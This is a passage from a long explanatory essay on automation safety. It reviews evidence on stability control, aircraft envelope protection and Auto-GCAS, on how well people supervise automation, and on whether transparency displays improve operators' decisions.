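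Cars without stability control had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 comparison crashes, or about 25 rollovers for every 100 comparison crashes. Cars with it had 98 rollovers and 986 comparison crashes, or about 10 for every 100, a reduction of 59.5 percent.

| Type of fatal crash | Cars | Light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Rollovers | 59.5% fewer | 74.0% fewer |
| All single-vehicle crashes, except those with pedestrians, cyclists and the like | 37.8% fewer (29.8 to 44.8) | 55.9% fewer (49.6 to 61.4) |
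| Multi-vehicle crashes in which the driver was at fault | 16.1% fewer | 16.1% fewer |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The brackets show 95 percent confidence bounds. This was not a randomised trial, and some models may have changed in other ways when they gained the system. Kahane reduced that problem by using at most three model years on either side of the switch. The last row of the table also supports the estimate. Drivers in most pedestrian collisions have not lost control of the car, so stability control should make little difference. If the newer cars had attracted more careful drivers, those collisions would probably have fallen too.

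The effect on minor crashes is much smaller. A 2011 NHTSA analysis found that stability control reduced a car's chance of being in any police-reported crash by 5 percent, and a light truck's by 7 percent. But the crashes it prevents are often deadly. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that it saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and more than 7,000 over the five years.

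### Should the car tell the driver?

When NHTSA wrote the 2007 rule, it had to decide whether cars should alert drivers when stability control was acting. Consumers Union wanted both a light and a sound, because its engineers had found that warnings made them aware of slippery roads earlier. NHTSA agreed that warnings could help someone driving in a straight line, but it saw no sense in drawing a driver's eyes to the dashboard during a skid.

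The agency had tested this in a driving simulator with a wet road. Drivers who saw a flashing light typically glanced at the instrument panel twice instead of once, but they did not lose control or crash significantly more often. Drivers who heard only a sound looked at the panel for about twice as long and left the road about twice as often, a difference that was statistically significant for older drivers. Toyota, which used both a sound and a light, suggested that drivers in the study had been looking for a light to explain the sound.

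This was a single study, and a road-safety group complained that the part on flashing lights had only 20 participants. NHTSA defended the sample but did not think the results justified banning either signal. It neither required nor prohibited an indication that the system was acting.

It did require one light to show that stability control had malfunctioned and another to show that the driver had switched it off. Drivers may not know when the system acts, but they can find out whether it is available. This arrangement suits stability control because a driver has no use for a report on the brakes during a skid, but can drive more slowly if they know before a journey that the system is broken.

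Manufacturers may also fit an off switch for stability control. When wheels spin in deep snow, the system may miscalculate the car's speed and brake or cut power while the driver is trying to get free. NHTSA also feared that without a switch, some enthusiasts would disable the system permanently. Stability control must come back on the next time the driver starts the car, with some exceptions for off-road modes.

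### What an Airbus will not let its pilot do

In a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back to avoid a mountain gets about as much lift as the wing can give, while the computers prevent a stall. They also prevent manoeuvres that would overstress the structure. Pilots rarely notice these limits because routine flights stay well inside the envelope.

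Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call these "hard" limits and contrast them with Boeing's "soft" ones. A Boeing warns its pilot about the limits of the flight envelope, but a pilot who insists can exceed them. Boeing's design principles make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft. MCAS fit poorly with those principles because pulling back on the control column did not stop it.

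A hard limit helps when the pilot makes a mistake, such as pulling too hard in fright, while a soft limit helps when the computer is wrong or when damaging the aircraft is better than hitting something. Kahn and colleagues conclude from both companies' good safety records that neither approach is inherently better, provided the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. They do not compare the accidents that each kind of limit caused or prevented, so their conclusion is reasonable but only loosely supported.

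Hard limits may also weaken operators' skills over time. Some critics raised this concern about pilots after the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus that its crew stalled after the autopilot had shut off. Bainbridge had earlier expressed a similar fear about plant operators.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, envelope protection on a Qantas Airbus A330 injured more than a hundred people while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs what happened.

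The A330 had three units that measured its angle of attack, and the flight-control computers compared all three readings. Normally they used the average of the first two. If either of those strayed far from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new data. This worked very well against a single false reading, but it failed if a second one arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the remembered value.

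At 12:40 local time, one of the units began sending spikes of false data. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. The crew heard intermittent warnings that they were flying too slowly (stall) and too fast (overspeed). The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated. The screen filled with caution messages, but none required urgent action or indicated a problem with the flight controls.

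Two minutes later, the computers treated two spikes as a dangerously high angle of attack and pushed the nose down. According to an ATSB briefing that a pilot quoted in the forum thread *Qantas A330 Emergency Landing in Learmonth*, this kind of protection acts even when the autopilot is off. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but nothing happened for about two seconds before the aircraft responded normally. By then, people without seat belts had hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

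The aircraft made a second, gentler dive less than three minutes after the first, while the crew were working through the messages. The crew could not silence the warnings, which continued for the rest of the flight. They landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 50 minutes after the first dive.

As on the 737 MAX, a false angle of attack led software on the Qantas flight to push the nose down, and many alerts obscured the cause. But nobody died, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that this flaw could have had a worse outcome. The false command lasted less than two seconds, and the captain then regained full control with plenty of height and no accumulated error to undo. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

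Better information might have helped the captain in the preceding two minutes, but probably not during those two seconds. The faulty unit kept producing bad data until someone switched it off, and the crew had a message about one part of the unit but none about the part that supplied the angle of attack. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this failure and redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit could not affect the calculation.

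### A fighter that pulls up by itself

According to Fabara (2012), the US Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which pilots flew working F-16s into the ground. These accidents killed 24 people. The pilots may have lost their sense of which way was up, or blacked out in a hard turn. Warnings had not solved the problem because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly.

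The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control instead. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its design rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
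2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding collisions is the collision-avoidance system's last priority because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system kept interrupting them, they would probably switch it off, and it could no longer save them.

The designers therefore had to find out how long the system could wait. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. These tests showed the latest moment at which pilots would still call an automatic recovery premature. The engineers call the time between that moment and the last possible recovery the nuisance budget, and the system acts within it.

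Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, also warn the pilot of a recovery. They move towards each other as it approaches and meet when it is about to begin. The design must let the pilot intervene during the recovery.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports one of the early saves, in which the pilot was unconscious. According to the FAA VAIL project, more than eight years after installation, no F-16 with the system had been lost in this kind of ground collision. Before then, the Air Force had been losing between two and three a year. Fleet size and flying hours have changed, so the periods are not strictly comparable, but the fall to zero is hard to explain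 unless the system caused much of it.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted Auto-GCAS. The absence of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued the chevrons, having seen the system work, and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what they would have flown themselves. Because they had worked closely with the system, they may have been easier to convince than other pilots. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) then interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. Lyons later told Air University, an Air Force institution, that pilots had not much liked the idea at first but had come to appreciate a system that could save their lives and rarely interfered.

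A worry about transparency also came up in the interviews. The chevrons show a pilot how close the ground is, and Lyons and colleagues warn that some pilots might use them to fly lower or more aggressively than before. The system's designers had assumed that pilots would not change how they flew.

Auto-GCAS is only partly a counterexample to the demand for transparency, because pilots cannot miss a 5-G pull-up and they know what the system does and when. It shows that a machine can safely take control without first getting the pilot's approval, even with great force, if it does so briefly and when almost any pilot would agree.

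### When a correction can safely go unseen

These systems suggest six conditions.

- **A wrong correction leaves a problem the operator can still solve.** The correction may be small, like the yaw damper's three degrees, or strong but brief. The original MCAS was neither, because its movements added up.
- **One bad sensor cannot trigger it.** The number of sensors is not enough, since the Qantas aircraft had three. The software must also handle disagreement between them properly.
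- **It serves what the operator is trying to do at that moment.** Stability control reads the driver's aim from the steering wheel. In deep snow it can misjudge the situation, and that is one reason for the off switch.
- **It rarely acts when it should not.** False activations do harm directly, and they also lead people to switch the system off.
- **The operator can easily get control back.** It helps if the correction ends by itself.
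- **The operator can find out that the system exists and whether it is working.** A driver can miss every activation of stability control and still see the light that reports a fault.

| | 737-300 yaw damper | Stability control | Airbus envelope protection | Auto-GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length of correction | Up to three degrees of rudder | Brakes on single wheels until the slide ends | Strong; under two seconds on Qantas 72 | Strong but brief |
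| Protection from bad data | A mechanical stop limits any error | Cross-checks steering against the car's motion | Three units, but one defeated the check in 2008 | Unclear |
| Agreement with the operator's aim | Yes, steady flight | Usually; not always in deep snow | Usually; not when the data are false | Almost always |
| False activation | About 70 malfunctions of all kinds, rate unknown | Rate unknown, but fatal crashes fell sharply | One known dive in 28 million flight hours | Rare, according to pilots |
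| Getting control back | Pedals can overpower it | Ends with the slide; some cars have a switch | Two-second delay on Qantas 72, then normal | Returns control by itself; pilot can intervene |
| Visible status | Warning light and switch | Lights for "fault" and "off" | Fault messages, but unclear ones in 2008 | Chevrons before it acts |

Of these conditions, the first has the most support, because it holds for all four systems and was not met in either MAX crash. The third fits the stability-control figures, which come from thousands of fatal crashes, but those figures measure the whole system and don't show how much following the steering wheel contributes. The condition about sensors comes from three accidents, all involving a false angle of attack. The one about easy reversal also depends mostly on the contrast between Qantas 72 and the MAX. The evidence on false activation consists of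 one good rate, from Airbus, and the opinions of a few F-16 pilots. The last condition is largely inferred from NHTSA's rule and the confusion in the Qantas cockpit, and no study here tested it.

The four systems also meet most of the conditions at once, so they cannot show which conditions are necessary. They are also well-known successes. If an automatic correction made its users slightly less safe without anyone noticing, researchers might never investigate it, and it would be left out of the table.

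## Can people supervise automation they do not understand?

Stability control and Auto-GCAS require very little from the people they protect. An autopilot requires more, because pilots have to notice when it is doing the wrong thing and take over. Studies and accidents suggest that people can often do this without understanding the automation, if its effects are easy to see and there is time to respond. They do much worse when the effects show up late or the instruments give conflicting readings.

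Writers on automation often treat three complaints about human supervisors as one: that they monitor the system poorly, understand it poorly, and lose the skill to take over. The distinction matters because poor monitoring calls for alerts, poor understanding for clearer explanations, and lost skill for more practice. The evidence is strongest for poor monitoring and weakest for lost skill.

### Pilots who saw the wrong mode and left it

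Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had twenty experienced airline pilots each fly a one-hour scenario in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and asked them how the automation worked. They also introduced problems, such as false mode displays and unsuitable mode settings. The pilots checked basic readings, such as speed and altitude, far more than the displays that showed what the automation was set to do. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself.

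One of the planted problems helps distinguish failure to look from failure to understand. Mumaw and Billman later described it in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. During cruise, the aircraft was in a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that it was in the required mode, VNAV PTH. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT indication and did nothing, so at most seven had failed to look. Many of the pilots whose aircraft flew past the descent point were surprised and could not explain why it had not descended.

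Advice to check the display more often would therefore have done nothing for more than half of the pilots who got this wrong. It is less clear why those nine went wrong, because an eye tracker cannot distinguish a pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" without knowing what it implies from one who looks at the letters while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman point out that people can also look straight at something unexpected and fail to see it. The original study found gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes and blamed those gaps as well as poor displays. With 20 pilots and one planted fault, the exact proportions don't mean much.

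In July 2013, a misunderstood automation mode contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode for changing altitude. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

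The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed. After the pilot moved the thrust levers, it switched to a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are. The pilot believed it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the speed had fallen more than 30 knots below the target and it was too late. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but it also found that Boeing's manuals and the airline's training had not adequately described the autothrottle's complicated logic.

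The display showed both the word HOLD and the falling airspeed. A crew that watched the airspeed could have saved the aircraft without knowing what HOLD meant. But pilots have less reason to watch the airspeed if they believe the automation is controlling it, so poor understanding probably made this crew monitor it less closely.

### Why people stop watching

An industry safety team reviewed 18 events in which airline crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In all 18, according to Mumaw and Billman, the crew's attention had already moved away from the flight path. Some pilots had chosen to do something else, such as paperwork, while others were disoriented. The team selected these events because the crews had lost awareness, so the events cannot show how often attention lapses without consequences. The team also found that poor alerts and bad data were among the causes.

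People may be unable to sustain visual attention for even the half hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit. More recent work cited by Mumaw and Billman suggests that performance can decline within 15 minutes, and that sustained watching is tiring and stressful. Pilots' minds wander, although they seem able to suppress this for a short period that they know will be important. This helps somewhat during an approach to land, but not during hours of cruise, when pilots don't know when a fault will appear.

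In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second supervisor is not a reliable fix.

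A person can miss a machine's failure without being complacent. Someone who checks a very reliable machine once an hour may be dividing their attention sensibly and still miss its only failure of the year. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often the person should have checked.

Asking people how much they trust automation doesn't settle the question either. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US military aviators a set of simultaneous computer tasks, with automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but they accepted more of its prompts when their workload was higher. Using it also raised their scores, so relying on it was mostly a good decision in this experiment. A sample of 17 could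 easily be too small to detect a modest link between trust and behaviour, but the result suggests that designers should measure what operators do.

Most of this research studies one person at a time, but an airliner has two pilots, one of whom is assigned to monitor. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) notes that very little research has looked at that pilot, or at how crews monitor together. Even so, laboratory tasks, flight simulators and accident reports have different weaknesses, and all three suggest that people monitor automation poorly.

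### What people lose by not doing the task

Even when they pay attention, people who only watch a process also seem to learn less about its current state than people who control it. Human-factors researchers describe the watchers as "out of the loop".

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept. When the expert system then failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. More automation generally went with lower awareness and slower recovery. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only approves a route can skip comparing the options, which they would have to do to choose one themselves.

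A second experiment had a less clear-cut result. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 university students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The boxes moved at different speeds, and there were too many to eliminate. The experiment compared ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the students had to take over three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was happening.

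The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They did worse when the computer also helped to devise strategies, possibly because they then had more to consider. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of the research, found that people recovered less well from automation failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions, so the arrangement that worked best in normal operation prepared them poorly for failures. Contrary to the simplest version of the theory, awareness was higher when the computer did the choosing, perhaps because the students had more attention to spare.

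### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, including both of these, to look for a general pattern. They expected a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and make it worse when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse.

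| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect, but four of the nine experiments on taking over found no harm from more automation. The ranks also record only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

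The researchers thought the danger was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them had measured that performance. The idea is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but two experiments are a weak basis for a design rule.

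Jamieson and Skraaning found in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. Only one of those four measured how people coped after the automation failed, and it found no effect. Students who have practised a task for an hour may respond very differently from operators who have spent years learning a plant.

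In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with varying levels of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and it improved their situation awareness. The researchers warned designers not to assume that findings from simple tasks apply to complex work.

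Several researchers behind the original analysis objected. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five criticisms:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the simulated plant, while the computerised procedures kept working. Better automated help might well make a valve fault easier to handle.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant readings were important, but not what those readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
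- There were only eight crews, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.
- It did not measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off.
- The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. Endsley has since agreed with Wickens and colleagues on most of the criticisms, but not the one about the valve, because automation often runs into problems caused by faults elsewhere. Endsley also pointed out that a valve stuck open in every scenario, so the crews may have been ready for it after the first scenario.

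The awareness test is the most serious problem, because the nuclear study's most striking result depends on it. But discounting that study doesn't provide the missing evidence about experts. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some of the laboratory findings with expert operators in a complex simulation. For now, the lumberjack effect is a reasonable warning about simple tasks, but it is still unclear whether it applies to skilled work.

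Endsley's main evidence that experts have these problems too comes from accidents. Endsley testified on the subject to the US House of Representatives in 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes, according to SA Technologies, the company Endsley founded. In a later analysis of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, Endsley classified 58 percent as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. Confusion about the automation was involved in 27 percent and difficulty directing it in 36 percent, and some events fell into more than one group. These figures show that trained crews do have these problems, but without a count of the failures that crews handled well, they cannot show that more automation makes failures worse.

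Laboratory experiments have also neglected failures like those in the 737 MAX accidents, in which working software acted on false data. In many experiments, the automation stops or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason, and the participant has to take over. In research on automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez found only two studies that fit the broader class of failure that includes the MAX accidents.

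### When the simple automation fails

One way to keep supervisors involved is to pair advanced automation that solves a problem with simple automation that draws attention to it. An experiment published in 2025 tested this with 192 people in simulated air traffic control. The simple automation highlighted aircraft likely to come too close together and left the person to separate them. The advanced automation separated them itself. Participants had one or both, and the automation failed once.

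When only the advanced automation failed, people who had both the simple and the advanced automation noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the advanced automation alone, and were 8 percentage points less likely to miss the failure. But when both failed together, they were 15 points more likely to miss it than people who had never had the highlighting. People who had only the simple automation missed failures most often, at a rate 42 points higher than people who had only the advanced automation.

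The participants had apparently come to rely on the highlighting to decide where to look. This fits poorly with the lumberjack effect, since the failure they missed most was in the simplest automation. It matters a great deal to designers whether a warning can fail at the same time as the system it is supposed to check. On the 737 MAX, the false angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS also produced a false stall warning.

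### Taking over, and the question of lost skill

Air France flight 447 shows how hard it can be to take over from automation even when the crew knows it has stopped. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers dropped their usual protection against a stall. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. The screen listed systems that had stopped working, but it showed no message identifying unreliable airspeed as the cause.

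The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for most of a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

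The pilots responded to the disconnection at once, so inattention does not explain how this started. Their main problem was that they did not understand what had happened, and the messages and the intermittent warning made it harder to work out. Poor flying skill also contributed, but French investigators found that the pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude, so they had never learned the skill rather than losing it to automation.

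The experiments on taking over from automation don't measure skill erosion either. Kaber and Endsley list the decay of manual skill among the consequences of automation, but students who spend 40 minutes eliminating boxes have no long-held skill to lose. Their difficulties after a failure must have another cause, such as not knowing what was on the screen.

Casner and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument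 had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

This supports half of Bainbridge's prediction. Pilots' manual control skills seem to hold up better than their cognitive skills. But the study compared only 16 pilots at one point in time and did not follow them over their careers, so it is too early to conclude either that airline pilots can no longer fly or that there is no reason to worry. The NTSB recommended more manual flying after the Asiana crash, noting that the airline encouraged full use of automation.

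### Supervising by results

The pilots in the 747 simulator who watched speed and altitude more than the mode displays were acting reasonably, because those readings show whether the flight is going well whatever mode the automation is in. Someone who knows what the result should be can often catch a fault this way, just as a passenger can tell that a taxi is going the wrong way without knowing how its satnav works.

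The supervisor also needs a response that works for many causes. The earlier Lion Air crew had the cutout switches. Air France's pilots had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, which is to set a known nose angle and engine power that will keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew works out what is wrong. A crew can use either response without diagnosing the automation, but they need to recognise the general kind of problem and to have practised what to do.

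Results can also reveal a problem too late, as they did on the China Airlines flight in 1985, so a person who supervises a machine by its results also needs to see how hard it is working to produce them.

A supervisor also cannot reliably predict from past results what the machine will do next. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 could not have known from the aircraft's behaviour that retracting the flaps would reactivate MCAS.

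## Does showing operators how the automation works make them better supervisors?

Showing people a machine's reasons usually helps them make better use of its advice, often because they accept more of the good advice. It is less clear that they get better at catching bad advice, which is the main point of having a supervisor. Whether they do seems to depend on what the display shows and how often the machine fails, and busy operators may do better with less information.

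### One experiment in detail

To test transparency, researchers keep the automation the same and vary how much the display shows about it. In a common design, a machine makes recommendations that are sometimes wrong, and a person decides whether to accept each one. Researchers count how many good recommendations the person accepts and how many bad ones the person rejects. They need both numbers because someone who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Many also time the decisions, ask people how hard they had to work, or pause the simulation to ask them what is happening.

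*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants managed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants had to weigh both plans against the commander's intent, incoming intelligence and the vehicles' capabilities. They completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In three of every eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

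The displays followed the three-level model of transparency. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty, with see-through wedges and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The acceptance and rejection rates below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency. The last column combines the two rates, based on the agent being right five times out of eight.

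| What the display showed | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

People who saw only the plan did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 62.5 percent of the time. The reasons helped people judge both good and bad recommendations. The uncertainty information helped them reject bad recommendations but made almost no difference when the recommendations were good.

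Sensitivity (d′), a measure from signal detection theory, separates better judgement from a greater willingness to agree. It equals z(good recommendations accepted) − z(bad recommendations accepted), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If people only become more willing to agree, both terms rise and d′ stays about the same. Calculated from the average rates in the table, d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then to 2.1, so the participants got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

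They also took no longer to decide, and their workload did not increase. These results strongly favor transparency. But each display contained everything in the one before, so the experiment cannot show whether the uncertainty information would have helped without the reasons. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

### More agreement, with or without better checking

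A series of Australian experiments used a similar task and found a less welcome pattern. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, after adjusting for conditions such as rain along the route. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time.

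The fuller display showed how the aid had calculated its scores. If the aid had left the rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol was missing from the bar chart but still visible on the map. A student who compared the two could find the mistake.

With this display, the students accepted more of the good recommendations but did not reject more of the bad ones. They also decided faster and reported less work and more trust. Overall, they became better at telling good recommendations from bad, but also more inclined to agree with the aid.

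Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with this kind of task and found the same combination. With greater transparency, people accepted more correct advice but did not reject more incorrect advice, and they became more inclined to agree. The two newest experiments did not show a significant gain in accuracy on their own. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had found a worse result, with greater transparency leading people to reject less of the incorrect advice.

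The machines' error rates may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. Mercado's agent was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, while the aids in the two Australian papers just described were wrong 20 or 25 percent. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested this more directly in an experiment with 193 people. A fuller display helped participants reject bad advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. People who expect few errors probably check less carefully, whatever the display shows.

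The types of error also differed. Mercado's participants could catch errors by comparing a plan with the commander's request, while the Australian students had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number in a chart, which is more tedious and closer to auditing.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* points out that experiments have usually presented transparency information together with a recommendation, which may encourage automation bias. An operator choosing between two vehicles can use a chart of their strengths to decide, but if the automation has already recommended one, the same chart can look like a justification for that recommendation.

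### Explanations of AI advice

In a study of more than 1,500 people, Bansal and colleagues (2020) found something similar for explanations of AI advice, such as highlighting the words that led a program to classify a review as positive. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the combined performance of person and AI.

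Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that explanations alone did not solve over-reliance. Designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's suggestion, reduced it more, but participants liked the most effective of these designs least.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggested that the results were disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit of catching a mistake. If reading the explanation is almost as much work as doing the task, skipping it is sensible. In experiments with mazes, explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route much easier to check.

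This idea fits the Australian results fairly well. Checking the aid's bar charts took effort, and most of the time it would have confirmed that the aid was right. The idea also gives designers a better goal than showing more information, because a display can explain the machine's reasoning completely and still leave the operator with too much to check.

All three teams studied people making brief decisions online, so their results may not apply to a trained operator who watches one system for years. They also measured how people responded to explanations, which doesn't show whether an AI system's explanation of its own behaviour is true.

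### Why the reviews disagree

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, the oldest from 2014. More than half were military. They sorted the experiments by what the participants had to do:

- **Responding to proposals (six experiments).** Transparency tended to improve decisions without adding to workload. Some experiments found no difference in accuracy, but none found a decline. The evidence on decision times was mixed.
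- **Supervising and stepping in (five experiments).** The results were moderately positive for awareness and performance.
- **Watching only (six experiments).** The results were unclear, partly because participants who had nothing to do produced little performance to measure.

Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, and just two found that transparency increased workload. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Some papers reported too few statistics for the reviewers to combine the results into an average, so the reviewers based their favourable conclusion on comparing findings study by study.

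Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined results from multiple studies in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, their analysis and earlier reviews link transparency to more accurate use of automation, with no increase in decision time or workload.

Rajabiyazdi analysed ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average across comparable studies. This does not show that transparency has no effect. An average can be too uncertain to support a conclusion because the studies are small, or because transparency helped in some and did harm in others.

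Rajabiyazdi's other work suggests that the second explanation matters. In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi reported finding little evidence that transparency is a general principle. Different ways of applying it had produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

The reviews also measured different things. Someone can use a machine's advice more accurately without improving on every measure of task performance, and a display can improve awareness while slowing people down. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled experiments that used almost the same task and display, so their clear average is less surprising.

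Both conclusions can be right because "transparency" covers displays as different as a battery icon, a sentence about fog and two screens of plant history. A designer could not learn much about any one of them from their average effect. The disagreement is a good reason to doubt that adding information will help by default, but not to dismiss the displays that did help.

### Information that makes errors easier to find

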